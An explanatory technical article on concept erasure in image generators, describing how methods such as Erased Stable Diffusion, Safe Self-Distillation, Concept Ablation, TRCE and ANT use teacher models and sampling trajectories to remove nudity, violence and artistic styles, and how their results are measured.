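# Unlearning harmful content in image generators with sampling trajectories and teacher models

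## How image models generate pictures and what it means to make one forget

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images from the internet, which include a lot of material that nobody wants a model to reproduce. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) recounts that the LAION datasets, used to train many open models, at first included child sexual abuse material.

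Concept erasure means changing a trained image model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Many papers call it concept unlearning. Nudity and violence are the usual targets, though researchers also erase painters' styles and everyday objects such as cats. Developers adjust the finished model because retraining it without the unwanted data would take too much computing time. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) put that time at roughly 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2, an open model, or about 17 years on a single graphics processor.

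### From noise to a picture

Most open image models use either diffusion or flow matching. Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, is a diffusion model and is used in much of the research on erasure. Newer models such as FLUX and Z-Image use flow matching. Both kinds of model make a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in a few dozen small steps. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers erasure for both kinds, uses 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 40 for Z-Image.

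The denoising steps operate on a latent, a compressed array of numbers, and a separate network decodes the last latent into pixels. The partly denoised latent at each step is called the state. The sequence of states from pure noise to finished image is called the sampling trajectory, and producing one trajectory is called a rollout.

The network learns to denoise from images that the trainer has damaged on purpose. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, sets out the procedure. Take the latent $x_0$ of a real image, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

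$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). As $t$ increases, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the caption $c$, and outputs an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise. Training lowers the squared error between this estimate and the true noise, which is known because the trainer sampled it. This method, called noise prediction, is the usual one for diffusion models.

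A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture. Subtracting the predicted noise from the state and rescaling gives

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c)}{\alpha_t}$$

Early in sampling this estimate is poor, so the sampler does not jump straight to it. The DDIM sampler (short for denoising diffusion implicit models), which the *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) credit to Song and colleagues in 2020, mixes the estimated picture with the predicted noise once more, at the slightly lower noise level of the next time $s$:

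$$x_s = \alpha_s\,\hat x_0 + \sigma_s\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c)$$

The network then runs again on $x_s$, and so on down to $t=0$.

Flow-matching models output a velocity instead, meaning the direction and speed at which the state should move. On the straight path $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ the velocity is simply $\epsilon - x_0$, and the network trains to predict that difference. Many pairs of image and noise pass through the same point with different velocities, Chen points out, so the network learns their average. The simplest way to sample is the Euler update:

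$$x_s = x_t + (s-t)\,\hat v(x_t,t,c)$$

Since $s$ is smaller than $t$, the factor in front of the velocity is negative and the state moves away from noise, towards data. (Some authors count time in the other direction, which flips the sign.)

To compare the two updates, suppose the latent is a single number, with a true image value of 2 and noise of −1. Halfway along the straight path, the state is 0.5. A perfect network would predict a noise of −1, or equivalently a velocity of −3. The Euler step from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.4$ gives $0.5 + (-0.1)(-3) = 0.8$. DDIM with the same mixing weights gives $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.8$. The two formulas are algebraically identical on the straight path, so an erasure method that corrects single update steps can work for both families.

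Both updates are also deterministic, so the starting noise, prompt and weights fix the whole trajectory, whereas some other diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step. Editing the weights changes the prediction at each step, and these changes accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's result. An edited model can therefore reach states that the original model never passed through. Much of the difference among erasure methods is in which states they train on.

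### Classifier-free guidance

Followed plainly, these updates tend to give pictures that match the prompt only loosely. Nearly all text-to-image systems strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed on models that take a class label, such as a breed of dog, where later models take a sentence. During training they replaced the label at random with an empty one, written $\varnothing$, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler extrapolates from the prediction without the label through the prediction with it:

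$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c) - w\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Writing $s_g = 1+w$ for the guidance scale turns this into a form that is easier to read:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s_g\,\big[\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

A guidance scale of 1 means no guidance. Higher scales make pictures sharper and more typical but less varied. The same extrapolation works on velocities.

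The bracket is the part that matters for erasure because it is the model's estimate of what the prompt adds at this state. If the prompt is "nudity", the bracket points towards nudity. Training can push the model in the opposite direction, and *Haste Makes Waste* (2026) describes the loss of Erased Stable Diffusion, which many later methods reuse, in this way. Guidance also makes erasure harder because it multiplies whatever remains of the bracket. At a scale of 7.5, which is common for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an edit that removes nine tenths of the bracket would still leave three quarters of the pull that the original prompt had without guidance.

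### Why developers edit the weights

A company that runs an image model on its own servers has simpler ways to control it. It can screen prompts, check finished pictures with a classifier, or add a safety term to the guidance during sampling. Stable Diffusion shipped with an output filter, but its weights are open, so anyone can download, modify and run the model without the filter. Zheng and colleagues start from the premise that, after release, only safety measures inside the weights are sure to stay with the model.

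Demand for unfiltered output is considerable. Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 40.6 million images posted to Civitai, a site where people share open image models and pictures made with them. The share the platform labelled unsafe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That label covers everything above the mildest rating, much of it presumably legal adult material. It also comes partly from automatic classifiers that wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Wagner and Cetinic also found that about 15% of the add-on models on the site imitate a particular real person, which may be a better indication of harm.

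In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 image models on eight sharing sites whose makers advertise them for services that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. About three quarters of these models were for sexual content. The count includes versions and copies separately, so there are fewer distinct models, but searching by advertised purpose will also have missed models whose makers don't advertise these uses openly. EU law has prohibited AI-generated non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may now place systems on the EU market only with adequate technical safeguards against such material.

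These figures also weaken the case for erasure somewhat. About 12% of the models that Wang and colleagues found were still available through an archive site after their original platform had banned them. Nobody can recall a model that is already in circulation, and a determined user has thousands to choose from. Editing the weights can only help with models that developers have not yet released. It may most help people who never asked for explicit pictures. When Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai with the single word "woman", most of the results were nudes.

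Many erasure methods make their edit with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ the edited model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, while at rank 8 the two thin matrices together hold 16,000. Training is cheaper this way, and since the original weights do not move, the model is less likely to lose unrelated abilities, as *Haste Makes Waste* notes. The developer does have to add $BA$ into $W$ before release, because a LoRA in a separate file comes off as easily as a filter. LoRA is also the hobbyists' tool. Some 94% of what people publish on Civitai consists of adapters, LoRA files among them, so the technique that takes a concept out of a model is equally at hand for putting one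 in.

### What counts as success

*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three requirements for a model that has had content erased. The model must not generate that content, either from ordinary prompts or from prompts designed to bring it back. It must still be able to generate everything else. The erasure must also last when other people later fine-tune the model.

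Lee and colleagues state the first two formally. Let $G(q)$ be the image that the edited model produces for prompt $q$, and let $F$ be a classifier that names the concept in an image. For a prompt that contains the erased concept $c^\star$, success means $F(G(q)) \neq c^\star$. For a prompt that contains any other concept $c$, it means $F(G(q)) = c$. A model that outputs only grey static would always meet the first condition but never the second.

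Researchers used an established method, Concept Ablation, to remove twelve artistic styles one after another from a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object. The erasure score stayed high throughout, but the model's ability to draw anything else collapsed, and by the twelfth removal its pictures had no meaningful content. The damage was worst for concepts whose text representations were close to that of an erased concept, so a retention test that covers only distant concepts will miss much of it.

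Researchers disagree on whether the third demand is fair. Zheng and colleagues leave later fine-tuning out of their threat model because someone who is free to retrain a model can in principle teach it anything again. Li and colleagues reply, in effect, that fine-tuning is not always an attack. People routinely adapt open models to a new character or drawing style, which can unintentionally bring back erased content.

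### The measuring tools

The same dozen or so tools recur across the literature. Those that matter most are these:

| Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|
| I2P | Prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate images |
| MMA, P4D, Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk | Adversarial prompts, optimised to draw out content that a model should not produce |
| NudeNet | Detects exposed body parts in an image |
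| Q16 | Detects inappropriate images of any kind |
| FID | Distance between the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better |
| CLIP score | How well an image matches its prompt; higher is better |
| GenEval | Whether an image contains the requested objects, in the right number, colour and position; higher is better |

A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt compiled I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) for *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). It covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Q16 is named after the sixteenth question on a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks about offensive content. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) presents a way to answer that question by steering CLIP, a network that matches images with text, towards human moral judgements.

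The main measure in most erasure papers is the unsafe rate, the share of generated images that a detector flags. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the prompts are ordinary. Some adversarial tests use a fixed list of prompts, while others optimise new prompts against the model being tested, which is usually a harder test.

The accuracy of an unsafe rate depends on the detector, and NudeNet is unreliable. It outputs a score, and researchers choose the cut-off. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked 1,800 detections by hand and found false alarms, misses and low overall accuracy.

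In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images, although none of them showed recognisable explicit anatomy according to the paper's own test. Blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets triggered the detector. The paper's replacement test raised no false alarms on a check set but missed 4 of 19 real cases. Undercounting explicit images makes a proposed erasure method look more effective than it is.

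Reported unsafe rates differ between papers even for the same unedited model. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zheng and colleagues report rates between 58% and 83% on the four adversarial sets, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, which uses a stricter cut-off, reports 63% to 89% on sets with the same names. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, built a common test bench for twelve methods because differences in data, metrics and settings had made published results so hard to compare. A gap of a few percentage points between two papers therefore means little, but it means more within one paper that uses the same images and detector.

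The quality metrics also miss some failures. FID and CLIP score are averages over many everyday prompts, so a model can lose one narrow ability without changing either score much. A low unsafe rate also doesn't show that the model preserved the rest of the requested scene. If the prompt is for a nude on a beach and the edited model returns an empty wall, the image counts as a success because NudeNet detects no nudity.

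### Teacher, student and on-policy training

A teacher is a frozen model, usually a copy of the original, whose predictions serve as training targets. For erasure, the trainer typically runs it with a harmless prompt, such as "a clothed person", and records the noise or velocity it predicts at a given state.

The student is the model being edited, and it usually starts as another copy of the original. It receives the same state as the teacher, along with the prompt for the unwanted content, and training adjusts its weights until its prediction is close to the teacher's target.

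Training is on-policy when the training states come from the student's own rollouts, so the student trains on the trajectories it will follow after release. Off-policy training takes its states from elsewhere, such as pictures the original model made beforehand. This takes less compute but can leave the student uncorrected at states that only it reaches.

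## A frozen copy of the model as teacher in Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) was one of the first methods to remove a concept by editing the weights of a text-to-image model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) developed it for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. The method needs no training images. The developer supplies a short erase prompt, such as "nudity" or a painter's name, and a frozen copy of the original model provides the training signal.

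### The training target

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces an image $x$. Gandikota and colleagues want to lower it for images that show the concept $c$, so they divide it by the probability that the image matches the concept:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. If the original model is equally likely to produce two images, and $P(c\mid x)$ is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the edited model should produce the second nine times as often as the first at $\eta=1$ and 729 times as often at $\eta=3$.

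A diffusion model has no direct way to compute $P(c\mid x)$, but Bayes' rule makes it proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. A noise prediction is also, up to a scaling factor, the gradient of the log probability at the current noise level. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the division into a subtraction of noise predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

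The subscript $T$ stands for the frozen teacher. The bracket is the one from classifier-free guidance, so the target is simply a guided prediction with a guidance scale of $-\eta$. Training gives the student $S$ the erase prompt and lowers the squared error:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \big\|\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|^2$$

Suppose the noise is a single number, and at some state the teacher predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, so the prompt adds 0.3. At $\eta=1$ the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, and at $\eta=3$ it is $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$. The student starts at 0.5, so to reach either target it has to drop below the unprompted prediction of 0.2.

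The method depends on the bracketed term containing the concept. To check this, Gandikota and colleagues amplified the term tenfold and decoded it into pixels. The images showed recognisable styles and attributes.

*FADE* (2026) applies this target to video models. Its teacher has already been through one round of editing, so the student only has to remove what that round left behind.

### Which states ESD trains on

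Each update starts with a rollout, in which the student receives the erase prompt and denoises from random noise up to a randomly chosen step. The teacher then predicts the noise at that step twice, with and without the prompt, and the student predicts it once with the prompt. One gradient step moves the student's prediction towards the target computed from the teacher's two predictions, and the next rollout uses the new weights.

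The 2023 ESD paper states that the weights being edited generate these partly denoised images. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describe ESD the same way. ESD therefore already combined on-policy states with a frozen teacher in 2023.

This limits what is new in later methods. Zheng and colleagues write that existing editors typically train on states that the edited model does not visit. ESD is an exception, and they leave it out of their supporting trajectory measurements, which compare OPSD-Erase with Concept Ablation and two other editors. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) had also applied on-policy distillation to concept erasure three months before OPSD-Erase. Anything new in OPSD-Erase must therefore be in its choice of target and in how much of each rollout it corrects.

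However, ESD's on-policy training is fairly limited. *Obliviate* (2026) points out that each update corrects a single state and ignores how the concept builds up over the whole path. In *EraseFlow*, Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) argue that ESD harms image quality and nearby concepts by picking the step uniformly at random.

The rollouts also cover a narrower range of states than real use. They start from the erase prompt alone, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which runs ESD as a baseline, generates them at a guidance scale of 3. A user who asks for a nude on a beach at the usual scale of 7.5 may well reach states that never came up in training.

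Another difficulty with taking states from the student is that once it stops drawing nudity for the prompt "nudity", its rollouts contain little nudity to correct, even if some other prompt would still produce it.

One variant of ESD is off-policy. To erase a single artwork, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, Gandikota and colleagues added noise to the real picture and trained on the result.

### Which layers change, and the first results

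The prompt influences Stable Diffusion's images through the network's cross-attention layers. ESD-x trains only these layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing painters' styles, where the edit should act only when the prompt names the painter. ESD-u trains the other layers, which work on the image whatever the prompt is. The same researchers recommend it for erasing nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Either version takes 1,000 updates, which Kim and colleagues put at about an hour on one consumer graphics card.

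The main test used the 4,703 prompts of I2P. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 images from the unedited model and 134 from ESD-u at $\eta=1$. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced 417. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity only from 83% to 92%, while the loss of classifier accuracy on pictures of everyday objects grew from 7% to 34%.

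To test style removal, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that a picture was by a given artist. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16). ESD-x lowered the average for imitations to 1.12, while Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the model during sampling, lowered it to 2.00.

Objects were harder to erase. Across ten classes, erasure reduced the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6%, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes from 78.2% to 63.2%. Some erasures were superficial. The model trained to erase churches mostly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of its images. The damage to other classes is unsurprising, since the ESD loss contains only the erase prompt. *CRCE* (2025) names this as the method's key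 limitation.

The edit partly carried over to other wordings. After training on descriptions such as "Parisian Iron Lady", the model drew the Eiffel Tower in 38 of 100 images prompted with its name, down from 79. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that even people with access to the weights could not easily circumvent the erasure, but Zheng and colleagues later measured unsafe rates above 50% for ESD on all four of their adversarial sets. ESD-style training has also badly damaged a newer model.

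### Two other targets from 2023

Two methods from the same year keep the squared error but change the target. Safe Self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), by Kim and colleagues, uses the prediction without a prompt as its target. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) presents Concept Ablation, which uses the prediction under a safe target prompt.

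The table continues the earlier example, with an assumed prediction of 0.4 at the same state for a safe target prompt such as "a clothed person". The last column shows the result at a guidance scale of 7.5 if the edit leaves the unprompted prediction at 0.2.

| Model | What the prediction for the erase prompt should equal | Value | After guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Its original value | 0.5 | 2.45 |
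| ESD, $\eta=1$ | Unprompted prediction minus the prompt's effect | −0.1 | −2.05 |
| ESD, $\eta=3$ | Unprompted prediction minus three times the effect | −0.7 | −6.55 |
| SDD | Unprompted prediction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Concept Ablation | Prediction under the safe target prompt | 0.4 | 1.7 |

ESD multiplies the push away from the concept by a guidance scale, so the result depends heavily on that scale. Kim and colleagues criticise this dependence. The target also specifies only what to avoid, so if the erased concept is nudity, many different pictures could replace it. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something completely unrelated.

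With SDD, the predictions with and without the prompt are the same, so the difference that guidance multiplies is zero. Guidance in Concept Ablation gives exactly what the original model would produce for the safe prompt, which makes the replacement predictable, provided someone has chosen a sensible one.

### Safe Self-Distillation

SDD takes its target from the student itself:

$$L_{\text{SDD}} = \big\|\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t,c) - \text{sg}\big[\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\big\|^2$$

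The stop-gradient operation, sg, treats the target as a constant when the trainer computes the weight change. Without it, training could reduce the difference between the prediction and the target by moving the unprompted prediction towards nudity.

Kim and colleagues do use a second model, which they call the teacher, but it plays a different part from the teacher in ESD. Its weights are a moving average of the student's:

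$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + 0.001\,\theta_S$$

This averaged model runs the rollouts that supply the training states, and it is also the model that the developer keeps at the end. The states therefore come from the model that will be used, though not strictly from the student. The average changes slowly, and after 1,500 updates, the usual length of training, the original weights still make up about 22% of it. Kim and colleagues chose this model for the rollouts because it keeps drawing the unwanted content for longer than the student does, which leaves more to correct.

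The image should look roughly as if the prompt left out the words for the concept. In one example, pictures for "Japan body" kept Japanese clothing and backgrounds but lost nearly all the nudity. A weakness of this target is that an unprompted model tends to finish whatever the state already shows. If a nude figure is visible halfway through sampling, the unprompted prediction will probably complete it, so the edit has to take effect earlier.

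Kim and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 images for prompts that paired a country's name with the word "body". NudeNet flagged 74% of the images from the unedited model. ESD-u with $\eta=3$ reduced this to 43%, ESD-x with the same setting to 14%, and SDD to 1.7%. Longer training would not have closed the gap, since ESD's images hardly changed between 1,000 and 2,000 updates. However, SDD altered unrelated pictures somewhat more than ESD-x and had a slightly worse FID (15.4 against 13.8), so part of its advantage may come from a stronger edit.

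ESD-x did better than ESD-u here, whereas Gandikota and colleagues found ESD-u better for nudity. The prompts probably explain the disagreement. I2P prompts are often long and rarely name nudity. With a two-word prompt, nearly everything in the picture comes from those words, and ESD-x edits the layers through which the prompt affects the image.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests instead that the negatively guided target causes ESD's weak removal of nudity, because other methods that use negative guidance also struggled. The paper's results support this only in part, since Safe Latent Diffusion also uses negative guidance and brought nudity down to 4.3% at its strongest setting.

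The case for SDD is stronger when many concepts must be removed. Pushes away from different concepts can cancel. If one concept adds 0.3 at some point and another subtracts 0.3 there, the combined push is zero. SDD avoids this by drawing each rollout from one randomly chosen concept and then giving the student a single prompt that lists all the concepts. When 20 concepts were removed at once, NudeNet flagged 13% of SDD's "body" images, compared with 47% for ESD-x.

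When SDD is trained for too long, the student produces geometric patterns or plain backgrounds that have nothing to do with the prompt. This is probably because its target changes as the student changes, with no frozen model to keep the target fixed. The averaged model mostly avoids this problem. When asked for sunflowers by Van Gogh, it still produced paintings of sunflowers without his style, while the student had shifted to photographs.

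### Concept Ablation

Kumari and colleagues ask the developer to name a replacement, which they call the anchor concept. "Grumpy Cat", a particular cat famous from the internet, becomes "cat", and a Van Gogh painting becomes a painting. The loss they derive uses a frozen teacher:

$$L = \big\|\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,c_{\text{safe}})\big\|$$

The derivation requires the student's whole sampling trajectory under the erase prompt to have the same probability distribution as the original model's under the safe prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two distributions. Because each denoising step is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the divergence breaks down into differences between noise predictions, one per step.

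Two large networks take up a lot of memory, so in practice Kumari and colleagues replace the teacher's prediction with the student's own prediction under the safe prompt, with the gradient stopped. This assumes that the student's prediction for "cat" stays about the same while it unlearns Grumpy Cat. Because the two prompts share a word, they add ordinary training on cat pictures to keep that prediction stable.

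The other shortcut is to avoid fresh rollouts, which are slow. Instead, the original model makes 1,000 pictures from safe prompts in advance, and training adds noise to these. Concept Ablation is therefore off-policy, and its states come from pictures of ordinary cats. Avoiding rollouts cuts training to around five minutes per concept. The method also works on pictures that a model has memorised from its training data, reducing the share of near-copies from 60% to 0.3% across eight cases.

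Its failures show how much the choice of states matters. After the removal of Van Gogh's style, the model still generated *The Starry Night* when prompted with its title. Kumari and colleagues then trained on noised images of the unwanted concept instead, again made in advance by the original model. This version also removed famous paintings and was slightly better at removing styles, but it did more damage to concepts related to specific characters such as R2D2. Neither version used the student's own rollouts, so the experiment does not show whether on-policy states would have worked better.

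Erasing one concept can also affect similar ones. Monet's style deteriorated a little when Van Gogh's was the target, and *All but One* likewise describes the method as affecting nearby concepts.

Kim and colleagues' more basic objection is that it is unclear what should replace "violence" or "nudity", whereas a cat is an obvious substitute for Grumpy Cat. Zheng and colleagues, who use the same kind of target, redirect nudity to clothed people and violence to peaceful scenes. They warn that a poorly chosen substitute can teach the model an unnatural or biased replacement.

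## Which denoising steps to correct in TRCE and ANT

ESD picks a random step for each update, so it corrects the beginning and the end of the trajectory equally often. Several later methods train on only part of the trajectory, because different steps determine different features of the image. Near the start, the state is almost pure noise, and the network can recover only large-scale structure, such as where a figure stands. Texture, faces and brushwork appear later, once the noise is low enough not to obscure small details.

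What a correction removes therefore depends on when it is applied. If the prompt is "a nude on a beach", changing the early predictions may produce a different figure, or none. Changing the later predictions adds clothes without altering the figure's place or pose, but this is harder because the model has already drawn the outline of a naked body.

This division into layout and detail is approximate. *SPARE* (2026) describes an experiment that switched the prompt from "green apple" to "red apple" during sampling. When the switch came after the first few steps, the apple stayed green, presumably because a large patch of colour is a coarse feature, even though it sounds like a detail.

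### How TRCE changes the effect of the prompt

*TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) corrects the early denoising steps after a separate edit that acts at every step. That edit handles prompts that imply sexual or violent content without naming it, such as "a photo of woman without clothes".

Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns a prompt into a row of vectors, one for each word or part of a word, and fills the unused places with an end-of-text marker. Every vector draws on the words before it, so the end-of-text vectors carry the meaning of the whole prompt. When Chen and colleagues blocked the image layers' attention to all the end-of-text vectors, the model drew a clothed woman. When they left one or two unblocked, the nudity returned.

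TRCE therefore edits how the cross-attention layers respond to the end-of-text vector. Each layer has a key matrix, which affects how much attention each part of the image pays to a vector, and a value matrix, which determines what the vector contributes. Let $W$ be either matrix. Let $e_i$ be the end-of-text vector of a harmful prompt, $e_i^{\text{safe}}$ the vector of the same prompt with a safe replacement, and $r_j$ a vector from a retention prompt. The new matrix $W'$ minimises

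$$\sum_i \big\|W'e_i - We_i^{\text{safe}}\big\|^2 + \mu\sum_j \big\|W'r_j - Wr_j\big\|^2$$

The first sum makes a harmful prompt act like its safe counterpart, and the second keeps other prompts working as before. The weight $\mu$, normally 0.01, balances the two sums. This problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes one matrix calculation and no training.

The harmful prompts combine 20 synonyms, which a language model listed, with 15 sentence templates. With a single synonym, the average unsafe rate on four adversarial sets after this edit was 57%, compared with 10% for all 20. Editing the vectors for the keywords instead gave 53%, so the choice of vector matters about as much as the number of synonyms.

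### Steering the early steps

The rest of TRCE is fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues run the original model on the harmful prompts and store 100 trajectories of 50 states each. They train on states from the first 25 steps. At each state $x_t$, a frozen copy of the original model supplies two strongly guided predictions, one for the erase prompt $c$ and one for the safe target prompt:

$$f_{\text{unsafe}} = \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \beta\big[\hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

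$$f_{\text{safe}} = \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \beta\big[\hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,c_{\text{safe}}) - \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The guidance scale $\beta$ is 15. Writing $\hat\epsilon_S$ for the student's prediction, under either the erase prompt or an empty one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \max\big(\|\hat\epsilon_S - f_{\text{safe}}\|^2 - \|\hat\epsilon_S - f_{\text{unsafe}}\|^2 + m,\; 0\big)$$

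with a margin $m$ of 0.01. Expanding the two squares cancels the student's own squared term, so while the loss is above zero its gradient with respect to the prediction is constant:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{erase}}}{\partial \hat\epsilon_S} = 2\beta\big[\hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,c_{\text{safe}})\big]$$

Training pushes the prediction away from what the harmful prompt adds and towards what the safe prompt adds. It stops once the prediction is closer to the safe value than to the harmful one by the margin.

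Suppose the noise is again a single number. The teacher predicts 0.2 without a prompt, 0.5 with the erase prompt and −0.1 with the safe one. Then $f_{\text{unsafe}}$ is 4.7 and $f_{\text{safe}}$ is −4.3. A student that starts at 0.5 has a loss of 5.41, which reaches zero when its prediction falls just below 0.2. The two extreme values only set the direction in which the student's prediction moves. The student never has to match either of them, whereas in ESD and Concept Ablation it has to match a target exactly.

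A second term, weighted at 100, keeps the student's unprompted predictions close to the original ones. It uses states from 2,000 unprompted pictures and covers all denoising steps, not just the early ones. The fine-tuning adjusts only layers that process the image and takes about five minutes on a consumer graphics card.

Chen and colleagues argue that changing even one early prediction can redirect the whole trajectory, because the sampler is deterministic. In the DDIM update, adding $\delta$ to the predicted noise at time $t$ moves the next state by

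$$\Delta x_s = \Big(\sigma_s - \alpha_s\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\Big)\delta$$

With no fresh noise to wash it out, this shift carries through to every later step.

Suppose a toy model can produce two equally likely pictures, a clothed figure at −1 and a nude at +1. Early in sampling, the state might be 0.1 and heading toward +1. A push of −0.2 moves it to −0.1, and the sampler then takes it to −1. Later, when the state has reached 0.8, the same push moves it to 0.6, and it still ends at +1.

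The toy model has no prompt, however. A real harmful prompt keeps pulling towards nudity at each remaining step. This is probably why the early correction did poorly without the cross-attention edit, as these unsafe rates from Chen and colleagues show:

| Model | I2P (sexual) | MMA | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.7% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 59.5% | 57.8% | – |
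| Cross-attention edit only | 5.1% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 11.9 |
| Early correction only | 13.9% | 35.0% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 35.0% | 11.0 |
| Both | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 12.1 |

The combined result is strong, although the adversarial prompts come from fixed lists and were not optimised against TRCE. Two of the lists are also short, and the final rates on Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk correspond to one image each.

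Most of the fine-tuning's benefit seems to come from matching the safe prediction, and little from pushing away from the unsafe one. A simpler version that only matches the safe prediction had an unsafe rate of 1.9% on I2P, compared with 1.3% for the margin loss, a difference of about six images over 931 prompts. Chen and colleagues chose by trial to correct the first half of the sampling steps, reasoning that details start to form around the middle. Their published ablations do not vary this cut-off.

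### ANT and reversed guidance

ANT, from April 2025, has the opposite timing. As Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, describe it, ANT preserves the original model's early predictions and reverses the direction of classifier-free guidance in the middle and late steps. In outline, the student's target under the erase prompt changes at a switching time $t^\star$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases}\hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,c) & t > t^\star \\[4pt] \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\big[\hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon_T(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big] & t \le t^\star\end{cases}$$

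The loss is the squared distance between the student's prediction and this target. After the switch, the loss has the same form as ESD's. With the same numbers as before, the target at $\eta=1$ stays at 0.5 early on, then drops to −0.1.

Like ESD, ANT needs no safe target prompt, but the layout from the early steps limits what the new picture can be, so an unrelated image should be less likely.

ANT also uses a saliency map to restrict training to the weights that most affect the erasure loss. The map scores each weight by how much a small change to it would change the loss, and only those with high scores are adjusted.

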